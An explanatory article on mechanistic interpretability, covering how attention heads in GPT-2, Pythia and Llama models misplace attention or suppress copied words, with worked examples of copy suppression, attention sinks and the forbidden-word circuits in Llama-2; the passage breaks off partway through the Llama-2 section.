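# Faulty heuristics in attention heads: how misplaced attention and suppression lead language models to wrong answers

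## How an attention head reads and writes, and where each step can fail

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Almost all of them are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains small units called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, have found that many heads follow rough rules. For example, one head copies names that appeared earlier, and another lowers the score of words already in the text. Such a rule is called a heuristic, and it is faulty if it gives the right result on most inputs but systematically fails on an identifiable class of others. In a 2023 case, adding two harmless words to a prompt made Meta's Llama-2 suppress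 a correct answer.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text produced by a fixed program called the tokenizer. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word may be several. The same word can also be split differently depending on what precedes it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) mention in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" can be a single token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Their small models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

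The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Attention heads add information from other positions, while the feed-forward part of the layer, or MLP, works on one position at a time. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Components can only add to the stream, so to remove something, a component has to add its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

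After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one stored direction per vocabulary token (the columns of the "unembedding" matrix). Each comparison gives a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as likely.

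### The head's formula

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the head's computation in the form most researchers now use. Write x(j) for the residual stream at position j. A head working at position i computes:

score(i, j) = (x(i) W_Q) · (x(j) W_K) / √d

a(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum over all k ≤ i of exp(score(i, k))

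output(i) = sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) × x(j) W_V W_O

The matrix W_Q turns the current position's vector into a query, and W_K turns the vector at every position up to and including the current one into a key. The dot product of the query and a key is large when they point the same way. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of these vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The second line applies the softmax again, over positions instead of vocabulary tokens, to get the attention weights. In the third line, W_V and W_O transform each position's vector, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at position i.

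An attention head uses W_Q and W_K only to compute its attention weights, and W_V and W_O only to compute what it adds. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines what the head reads, while W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Once a head has given a position a certain weight, how it arrived at that weight doesn't change the position's effect on the output.

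Induction heads show the two circuits working together. If the text contains A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A reads the earlier B and makes B a more likely prediction. In the small models Elhage and colleagues studied, these heads developed only with at least two attention layers, because an earlier head has to record at B which token came before it. The match does not have to be exact. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that, at the end of "gleam" in a poem, reads the line break after "dream" and predicts a line break. This head differs from an ordinary induction head only in its QK circuit, which matches on the vowel sound. Its OV circuit still copies the token the head reads.

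Because reading and writing are separate, a head can fail at either step or both. The QK circuit may put weight on a word that is irrelevant to the head's usual function (spurious attention), so that a working OV circuit writes the wrong information. Or the head may read correctly but write something harmful, as when a suppressor head, which lowers the logit of whatever it reads, reads the right answer.

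### Bugs from the separation itself

A head can also make errors when neither circuit is badly trained on its own. The simplest example comes from transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model as a table of word pairs, which predicts the next token from the present one, plus a collection of "skip-trigrams". Each skip-trigram has three tokens: an earlier source token, the present token, and the next token whose logit changes. In "keep … in mind", the source is "keep", the present token is "in", and the head raises the logit of "mind". A head that helps with "keep … at bay" attends from "at" to the same source and raises the logit of "bay".

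Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its effect on the logit of a possible next token is the attention weight from the current token to "keep", multiplied by the amount "keep" would add to that logit at a weight of 1. Say the weight is 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and at a weight of 1 "keep" would add 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay". After "in", the head adds 1.5 to "mind" and 1.0 to "bay". After "at", it adds 1.2 to "mind" and 0.8 to "bay". The head therefore also promotes the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and after "at" it raises "mind" more than the correct word, "bay".

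No choice of numbers avoids this problem. Attention weights are never negative, so if the head raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", "keep" must have a positive effect on both words. The head therefore also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". The present token changes only the attention weight, which multiplies both effects equally, so the boosts to "mind" and "bay" stay in a ratio of 3 to 2 after either preposition. Other words in the text can reduce the weight on "keep", but this also scales both boosts equally. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the head can represent only functions of three tokens that have the form f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c). Separating "in mind" from "in bay" would require a term that depends jointly on b, the preposition, and c, the word that follows it.

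The model can repair the error in other ways. Its table of word pairs can make "bay" more likely after "at", and a second head could take over one of the phrases, though that head might have been more useful elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues think that sharing the head is probably worthwhile on balance and "also, in some sense, a bug", and they report finding such cases often. They did not measure how much the bugs reduce accuracy. For larger models, they only presumed that other components would partially mask the effect.

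### Weights that must add up to one

The softmax over positions makes the weights sum to one, so more attention to one word leaves less for the others. If a head gives the relevant word a score of 4, the first token of the text 3 and one other word 0, the weights are 72%, 27% and 1%. Adding an irrelevant word that also scores 4 lowers the relevant word's weight to 42%. Its contribution to the output shrinks by about two fifths, although the word and its score haven't changed.

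The same constraint prevents a head from assigning zero weight everywhere when nothing in the text suits it. In practice, most of the weight then goes to one token with little meaning, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the choice of the first token to the rule that positions can only attend backwards. This rule makes the first token an unusually stable place to put weight, because every later position can attend to it and it receives nothing from them.

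Sinks are common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that on average gave the first token more than 80% of their attention. These made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in the model with 8 billion parameters and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the one with 405 billion. The researchers also examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Of the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe had the largest value vector (the vector that the head would pass on) and the beginning-of-text token had the smallest. By default, this head therefore adds almost nothing, because the vector it weights so heavily is tiny.

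*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the sink as a gate on the head's output. If the sink's value vector is close to zero and its attention weight is s, the head's output is about (1 − s) times what it would be from the other tokens alone. At s = 0.95, the output is about a twentieth of that size.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that at least one kind of task requires a sink. In this task, the model must output the average of the preceding content when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. If a one-layer model leaves a fair amount of weight on ordinary tokens when the trigger is absent, its value matrix has to shrink those tokens' values to nearly zero to produce the right output, which leaves almost nothing to average when the trigger appears. The model must therefore put almost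 all the weight on the opening token whenever the trigger is absent. For deeper models, the theorem is weaker, showing only that some layer must form a sink at some position. The paper also constructs a solution without a sink, using ReLU attention, a variant whose weights need not sum to one.

Another remedy, described in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), is to multiply each head's output by a learned gate that can go to zero independently of the attention weights. Models trained this way showed no sink. *What Broke & Why* (2026) later reported that the first token's average share of attention was 46.7% without the gate and 4.8% with it. Giving each head a dummy position to absorb the spare weight works less well. In an experiment described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the dummy absorbed that weight in some heads, but the first token remained the sink in others.

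Some sinks may be useful, though. Barbero and colleagues took a model that had always seen the opening token during training and removed that token at test time. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. They think sinks keep deep models from blending their tokens together too much. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper about models that take images as well as text, cites an analysis according to which the sink carries global information that shapes the output. The claim that a head is inactive when it attends to its sink is well supported where someone has measured the value vector, as in the apostrophe head, and is a reasonable guess elsewhere.

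### Finding out whether a head matters

High attention to a token does not always mean that the token is important, as attention sinks show. The attention weight is multiplied by the token's projected value vector, which may be small, or may be large but point in a direction that doesn't affect the candidate answers. Even when the resulting contribution is relevant, another head may cancel it.

Experiments suggest that attention weights are an unreliable guide to what affects a model's predictions. Kadem and Zheng's review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), revisits a 2019 dispute on this point. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that deleting highly attended tokens often had little effect, while deleting tokens that received little attention was sometimes catastrophic.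 Much of that work used networks older than the transformer, but transformers show the same problem. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two first-layer heads with equally concentrated attention in a transformer for tabular data (not a language model). Removing one head had a large effect on the predictions, while removing the other did not.

So a claim about a head needs more than a picture of its attention. Three methods do most of the work.

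Direct logit attribution measures how much a head directly raises or lowers a token's logit. Because the final vector is a sum, this contribution is the dot product of the head's output at the last position with the token's direction. If the result for "Rome" is −2, the head directly lowers the logit of "Rome" by 2, leaving aside a normalization step that rescales the whole sum. The difference between the results for two tokens is often more useful, since only differences between logits affect probabilities, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads that way. The method does not measure a head's indirect effects, which come from changing what later components read.

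Ablation removes a head's output and measures what changes. If the probability of "Rome" falls from 95% to 60% when the head's output is set to zero, the head was helping, directly or indirectly. Many researchers substitute the head's average output instead, because the rest of the model may never receive a zero in normal operation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to evidence that the measured quality of a proposed circuit changes with the ablation method. A head may also matter even when removing it has no measurable effect. Another head may do the same job, or later components may make up for the missing one, which is called self-repair.

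Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the two prompts are "Paris is in" and "Rome is in", and inserting one MLP's output from the Paris run into the Rome run flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". This ties the component to the information that differs between the prompts, which ablation cannot do. Researchers often report a recovery fraction, which *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines as the share of the damage from an ablation that restoring a component repairs. Even full recovery does not show that the component is sufficient on its own, because the rest of the model is still running and may contribute much of the result.

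Patching can also identify the wrong head. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which one worked example contradicts the others. Patching a clean output into a head that only detects the contradiction also removes the contradiction for every later head. The answer improves, so the patched head appears to have caused the error. The study therefore relies on logit attribution to find the heads that follow the bad example.

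### Suppressed answers and confident mistakes

These effects are easier to measure in log-odds than in probabilities, which bunch up near 0 and 1. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about 9.2 at 99.99%. In a softmax, a token's log-odds equal its logit minus a quantity that depends only on the other tokens' logits. A head that lowers a token's logit by 3 and leaves the other logits unchanged therefore lowers its log-odds by exactly 3, whatever the starting probability. The same change lowers a probability of 50% to 4.7%, but a probability of 99.99% only to 99.8%.

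Lowering one token's logit also changes the probabilities of the other tokens. Suppose a model is completing "The Colosseum is in the city of" and, for simplicity, only three continuations are possible. Something inside the model then lowers the logit of "Rome" by 6.

| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 6 | 94.7% | 0 | 4.2% |
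| Naples | 3 | 4.7% | 3 | 84.4% |
| Milan | 1 | 0.6% | 1 | 11.4% |

"Naples" ends up at 84% although its logit never changed. It was already two logits ahead of "Milan", so it became the clear favorite once "Rome" was suppressed. A search for a component that promotes "Naples" would find none, because the error comes entirely from suppressing "Rome". The outcome also depends on the logits of the other candidates. If ten cities were tied at a logit of 3, suppressing "Rome" would leave each of them at about 10%, and the output would be visibly uncertain.

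People would call the 84% answer "confidently wrong", which can mean two things. The model may put a high probability on a wrong token, which the softmax shows, or the text may state something false without a hedge such as "I think" or "possibly". Either can happen without the other. A model that samples its output can pick "Naples" at a probability of 12% and still state it without hedging. It can also write "I'm not certain, but it may be Naples" with high probability on every token, if it has learned to hedge at such points. Logit attribution and patching on a single next token concern the model's probabilities. They don't show whether the wording sounds sure, which depends on style and training.

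### One head, several jobs

One attention head can do several jobs, although descriptions such as "the head that copies names" assume it has only one. Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5 using HeadVis, a tool they built for viewing a head's behaviour over a broad sample of text. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps to track the width of a line of text, attending from one line break back to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two parts of a year (the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the fragments of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's internal vectors for the three behaviours fall into separate clusters, which is good though not conclusive evidence that the jobs are unrelated. The head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a cutoff that would be hard to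 guess from the examples.

Some heads are harder to divide into separate functions. One appeared in earlier work to specialise in answering multiple-choice questions, but on general text it seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, with multiple choice as one small instance. Luger and colleagues lean towards calling this a single broad function, but say they are not fully convinced. A study that names a head's function therefore describes what the head does on the inputs tested, and ablating the head to fix one error may disrupt functions that were not tested.

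The words a head attends to can also mislead a reader about why it attends to them. A third head in the same model tends to attend between a place and something that does not belong with it. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". It had found a mismatch of countries there too, although the text at that position is only an article. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

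## Heads in GPT-2 that suppress words already in the text

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, in 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by current standards, which makes it convenient to study. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain everything that one of its heads, L10H7, does. Numbering starts at zero, so this head is in the second-to-last layer. They found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 lowers that word's logit, and that this is mainly what the head does on all kinds of text. They named this copy suppression.

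### One sentence, step by step

The opening "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". By layer 10, earlier components have made "love" a likely next word after "and" because it already appears in the text. Researchers can see this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer's residual stream as if that layer were the last.

L10H7 then computes its query from the residual stream at "and", which now contains the prediction "love". The head's QK circuit matches a predicted word to an earlier occurrence of the same word, so the head attends from "and" back to "love". Its OV circuit maps the information at that position to roughly the negative of the output direction for "love", which lowers the logit of "love". If "war" was a close second, it becomes the most likely next word, just as "Naples" did once "Rome" was suppressed.

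Many such cases occur in real text. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", earlier layers predict "Adobe" again. Head L10H7 suppresses that prediction, which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues first examined the 5% of predictions on web text where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, three conditions held: a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, it was one of the two words to which the head attended most, and it was one of the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. The sample included only predictions that the head improved, so the 80% figure does not measure how often the head lowers the logit of a correct word.

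The researchers also tested the head's weights directly, without any text. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would output if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would lower most. To test the QK circuit, they used each token's output direction as the query, as if the model were predicting that token. The same token got the highest attention score in the vocabulary 95.7% of the time. A further test suggests that the head responds to predictions and isn't simply matching similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to represent incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones. When the researchers replaced the prediction in the query with the representation of an incoming token, the pattern was different.

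To put a number on the whole account, they built a stripped-down version of L10H7 that could do only what copy suppression requires. It could lower the logit of a token it attended to, but could have no other effect on the output. It could also respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, while the contributions from all other tokens were fixed at their averages. The score was:

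effect explained = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(no head)

Here D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. "No head" means replacing the head's direct effect with its average. The stripped-down head explained 76.9% of the effect. It explained 95.2% with only the restriction on reading and 81.1% with only the restriction on writing, so most of what the account misses is in what the head writes.

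That is unusually complete for a claim about a single head, but the stripped-down version still uses the real head's attention weights, and McDougall and colleagues say they cannot predict exactly when the head will activate or how strongly. A stricter test, in which the query could contain only the directions of predicted tokens, recovered less of the effect. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post accompanying the paper, that L11H10, a head in the last layer, also suppresses copied words, though to a lesser extent.

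### The heads that voted against Mary

Researchers already knew both heads from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), where they had looked like a mistake. That paper traced how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across sentences of this kind, the model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

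To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Mary's lead fell sharply when they did this to L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0, which they called "name mover" heads because they attend to "Mary" and copy it. Mary's lead grew when they did it to L10H7 or L11H10, so these heads must normally reduce it. The researchers called these two "negative name mover" heads because they attend to names much as the name movers do, but lower the logits of the names they attend to.

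Copy suppression explains this behaviour. In the indirect-object task, the right answer is always a word already in the text, and the name movers predict it strongly. A head that lowers the scores of copied words therefore always lowers the score of the right answer. On ordinary text, the same suppression reduces the model's loss. It also does little harm in the task, since the model still nearly always predicts "Mary".

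The two heads also complicate ablation experiments. If a researcher removes the three name movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens and the negative heads suppress it less, so Mary's lead falls by less than the name movers had contributed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this experiment to L10H7 and L11H10.

### Why training might produce such a head

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads help the model to hedge. During training, the loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Suppose copying heads give a repeated word a probability of 99% in situations where it is right only 80% of the time, and a single alternative accounts for the rest. The average loss is 0.93. A negative head that lowers the word's logit by 3.2 reduces its probability to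 80% and the average loss to 0.50.

In this example, the suppressor makes the prediction worse in four cases out of five, because it lowers the probability of a repeated word that is correct. In the fifth case the repeated word is wrong, and the improvement there makes up for the other four. The repeated word remains the model's top prediction in all five cases, so always choosing the most likely word would produce the same text with or without the suppressor. McDougall and colleagues mean this kind of improvement when they say that L10H7 improves calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. They add that they do not know why language models develop these heads.

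*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) offers some support for the idea that suppression corrects copying. Dahiya and Blondin tested checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, a family of open models, on the indirect-object task. Early in training, the models get worse at it. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the version with 160 million parameters gives the right name the higher probability in only 32% of prompts, well below the 50% expected by chance, even though its loss on ordinary text is still falling. Nine other training runs of the same model show the same dip.

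Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the dip to heads that copy the repeated name, "John" in the example. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated, the right name's logit rose by 0.80 relative to that of "John". When they changed only the information that the heads read at the first "John", the heads' contribution shifted to the substituted name, which is good evidence of copying. The head that would later do most to lower the logit of "John" was barely working during the dip, giving the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. Performance recovered as this head developed. Transplanting its fully trained weights into the early model produced between 35% and 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size.

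Copying appeared before suppression, as one would expect if suppression corrects copying, but the order alone does not prove that one caused the other. The Pythia head also lowers the wrong name's score, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 reduce the right name's lead, so they should not be treated as the same head in different models.

### When the prompt contradicts a fact

Suppression matters more when copying and memory give different answers. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple", and it favoured the copied word in 96% of prompts. Whether that is an error depends on how one reads "Redefine". Ortu and colleagues describe copying as the correct mechanism in one place and count it towards a "factual error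 rate" in another.

They then measured how far each head favoured one answer over the other. All the influential heads attended to "Google", including those that favoured "Apple". Two of these heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the total push towards the fact. They lowered the false word's logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, rather than retrieving "Apple". When the researchers removed both heads, factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

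Next, they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by 5, and factual answers rose to about 50%. More attention to "Google" makes the model less likely to say "Google" because these heads suppress the words they attend to. In Pythia-6.9B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters, the same change to three heads reduced the error rate from 70% to 50%. This is a strong intervention, since it can turn an attention weight of 0.4 into 2, and the softmax never produces a weight above 1.

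### False statements or any repeated word?

Ortu and colleagues tested L10H7 and L11H10 only on prompts where the repeated word was false. Their results therefore don't show whether these heads recognize and suppress false statements or suppress everything the model is about to copy.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these heads specifically target falsehoods. They put the true answer into the first sentence, so that the prompt in effect read "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening them should not have affected the answer. But the share of correct answers declined steadily as the researchers raised the heads' attention to "Apple". With that attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the correct word less than 70% of the time. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70%, and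 its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

This is strong evidence for general copy suppression, and it agrees with the analysis of the weights, which found that L10H7 suppresses almost any token it attends to. The circuit has no mechanism for checking whether a statement is true, so the heads help with false prompts only because the word they suppress happens to be false. However, the experiment amplified attention artificially, so it does not show how often these heads cause an unmodified GPT-2 to miss a correct answer.

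Campregher and colleagues also checked that the effect was specific to these heads. When they amplified randomly chosen heads in the same layers by a factor of up to 10, GPT-2 mostly kept repeating the false word.

If the heads only suppress "Google", "Apple" must come from somewhere else, often the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With attention to the false word multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the fact in 71% of these prompts. In the other prompts, it gave the fact only 23% of the time and neither the fact nor the false word 45% of the time. Because the intervention raises attention only to the false word, other heads can still copy "Microsoft" from the subject. Much of GPT-2's apparent gain in factual recall therefore probably came from copying the answer in the subject instead of the false word. Pythia-6.9B seems to recall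 more, since its factual answers rose from about 30% to about 40% on prompts without the answer in the subject.

### Wording, subject matter and model

Both papers that re-examined these results in 2025 came from the University of Amsterdam and share an author, Maria Heuss, so they are not entirely independent. The second, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found a flaw in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. On a corrected set of 6,098 prompts, multiplying the attention by 5 still raised factual answers from 5% to 46%, so the flaw did not cause the main effect.

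The wording of the prompt changed the results considerably. Campregher and colleagues tried other sentence structures, such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-2 predicted the fact when the two heads' attention to the false word was multiplied by different factors. A factor of 1 is the unmodified model.

| First sentence | Second sentence | × 0 | × 1 | × 2 | × 5 | × 10 | × 100 |
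|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.7% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 0.7% |
| "Consider" | Plain | 5.1% | 21.9% | 49.0% | 76.5% | 54.3% | 0.1% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 29.0% | 44.8% | 0.6% |

When the two sentences differ in form, GPT-2 copies less to begin with, and a smaller boost is enough. This fits the behavior of induction heads, which copy more readily when the text repeats itself. At a multiple of 100, the model almost never gives the fact, because the change is so large that its predictions break down.

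Dotsinski and colleagues removed the repetition by rewording the prompt as a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". On 4,329 such prompts, the unmodified GPT-2 gave the fact 49.8% of the time, about as often as it did with the original wording and the heads amplified. Amplifying the heads as well raised this to 94%, counting only answers that were either the fact or the false word. But GPT-2 now gave neither on more than 1,300 prompts, so it gave the fact on only about 64% of all prompts.

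Changing only the opening word affected how often GPT-2 gave the fact. With "Review" in place of "Redefine", it gave the fact in 1.9% of prompts, and in 30.8% after amplification. With "Validate", it did so in 6.3%, and in 50.2% after amplification. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that such words encourage copying to different degrees.

The effect also depended on the topic. The researchers sorted the original prompts into 26 categories, and two of these, cars and computers, made up more than half the data. Most prompts in these two categories are about who makes a product whose name begins with the maker's name. After amplification, the fact ranked above the false word only in those two categories and in internet and telecoms. The researchers found a smaller effect in a second collection of facts with different topics, but GPT-2 could handle only 228 of its prompts, too few to support a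 firm conclusion.

Campregher and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 favoured the fact over the false word in every category tested, though with varying strength. The kind of answer, such as a language or a place, made more difference than the kind of subject. Heads in Pythia-6.9B were more specialised. L24H5, for instance, supported the false word in some categories and the fact in others. Its average effect across all prompts was only 0.03 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

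Results for the larger and newer Llama 3.1 8B were weaker still. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly promoted the false word, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off that one head, or multiplying the attention of the two strongest fact-promoting heads by 5, raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. This model may spread suppression over many heads, or the logit lens may fail to find the right ones. Researchers did find suppressor heads in the earlier Llama-2, using a different task. These experiments all used base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so they provide little evidence about how an assistant would treat a false claim from a user.

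### A head that avoids the same word

L10H7 attends to a word and lowers its logit, whereas another GPT-2 head, L1H5, suppresses attention to repeated words. In L1H5, words attend to related words, so "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "green" and "blue". But "dog" does not attend to itself or to another "dog" in the text. If no related word is available, the head attends to the beginning-of-text token, as many heads do when there is no relevant token to attend to.

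An attention map would therefore be misleading about both heads. L10H7 attends to the repeated word but makes it less likely. L1H5 does not attend to the repeated word, so it passes on no information from that position. This does not lower the word's logit, and any other head can still copy the word.

L1H5 can avoid repeated words because its attention score depends almost entirely on which two tokens it compares, and hardly at all on where they are. The score of a token with itself is x W xᵀ, where x is the token's vector after the first MLP and W combines the query and key matrices. Only the symmetric part of W affects this score, which one can write as a sum over directions:

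score(x, x) = sum over i of λᵢ (pᵢ · x)²

The pᵢ are the eigenvectors of the symmetric part, and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue raises a token's score with itself, and a negative one lowers it. For two different tokens x and y, each term becomes λᵢ (pᵢ · x)(pᵢ · y), which can be positive even if λᵢ is negative.

A small example shows how this favours related words over identical ones. Suppose one direction represents "is an animal" and has an eigenvalue of 1, while another distinguishes between animals and has an eigenvalue of −1. If "dog" is at (2, 1) and "cat" is at (2, −1), then "dog" scores 4 + 1 = 5 with "cat" but only 4 − 1 = 3 with itself. If the negative eigenvalue were zero, both scores would be 4.

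In L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues are negative. That count alone is weak evidence, because about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix would be negative too. Better evidence is that tokens' attention scores with themselves increase when the negative eigenvalues are set to zero, and increase further when the sign of those eigenvalues is reversed at half strength. Related words still score highly with one another. The experiment recalculated attention scores from the weights alone, so it does not show whether avoiding repeated words makes GPT-2's predictions better or worse.

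## The heads that keep Llama-2 from saying a forbidden word

Suppression is useful when someone has asked a model not to say a word. In *Forbidden Facts*, Tony Wang, Miles Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to trace everything in Meta's Llama-2 that makes it obey such a request. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter chat version, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. GPT-2 would have been easier to analyze, but according to Miles Wang's separate write-up, the team could not get reliable results from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions.

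### The forbidden fact task

Each prompt asks for a truthful one-word answer, names a forbidden word and ends with an unfinished statement, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the forbidden word is "California", the model cannot both obey and give the true answer. The researchers call this a competing prompt. A noncompeting prompt uses the same statement but forbids a wrong answer, such as "floor", so the model can say "California". Both prompts forbid a word, so any difference in the model's behaviour comes from which word is forbidden.

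The dataset has 2,634 prompts that passed two filters. Llama-2 had to know the fact, as judged by whether it gave the right answer when only a wrong one was forbidden, and forbidding the right answer had to make that answer substantially less likely. On these prompts, forbidding the right answer instead of a wrong one divided the right answer's odds by about 1,100 on average (the mean change in the base-10 logarithm of the odds was −3.055). The model can still say a word after suppressing it this strongly, because a cut of that size lowers a probability of 99% to about 8% but lowers one of 99.99% only to about 90%.

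The second filter raises the average because it removes prompts on which the instruction had little effect. The 1,100-fold cut therefore describes how strong the suppression is when it occurs, and is a poor guide to how often Llama-2 obeys.

### Scoring 1,057 components

At the last position of the prompt, the final vector is a sum of 1,057 terms: the initial vector of the last token, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 MLPs. Anything the model does to avoid "California" has to reach the prediction through these terms. To find out which terms matter, the researchers ran both prompts and, for one component at a time, put its output from the competing run into the sum from the noncompeting run. They call this first-order patching:

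effect(i) = average of [ LO(rᵢ(competing) + sum over j ≠ i of rⱼ(noncompeting)) − LO(sum over all j of rⱼ(noncompeting)) ]

Here rᵢ is the output of component i at the last position, and LO is the log-odds of the correct answer after the sum goes through the final normalization and softmax. A negative effect means the component makes the correct answer less likely when that answer is the forbidden word.

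Unlike ordinary activation patching, first-order patching holds all other terms fixed, so it measures only a component's direct effect on the prediction. This keeps the scores simple, but the method finds only the last step of the mechanism. Suppose an early head marks "California" as forbidden by writing to that word's position, far back in the prompt. That head may be essential, but its score doesn't include this effect because the head wrote to a different position from the one where the model makes its prediction.

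Log-odds are convenient here because independent effects multiply the odds, so their changes in log-odds add. If patching one component divides the odds of "California" by 10 and patching another, independent component divides them by 5, patching both should divide them by 50. The researchers patched components together and found that they were roughly, though not perfectly, independent.

The measure is ambiguous because a component gets a negative score whether it lowers the logit of "California" or raises the logits of "Nevada" and "Oregon". Either change lowers the log-odds of "California".

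### Thirty-five components

The researchers ranked the components and patched them in cumulatively, starting with the strongest suppressors. The first 35 (28 attention heads and 7 MLPs) were enough to produce the same suppression as patching all 1,057. The workshop version of *Forbidden Facts* had reported 41, and Miles Wang reports that the top 15 account for about 80% of the effect. The counts were almost the same for the larger models, 36 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 34 for the 70-billion-parameter one, although the largest model has about five times as many components.

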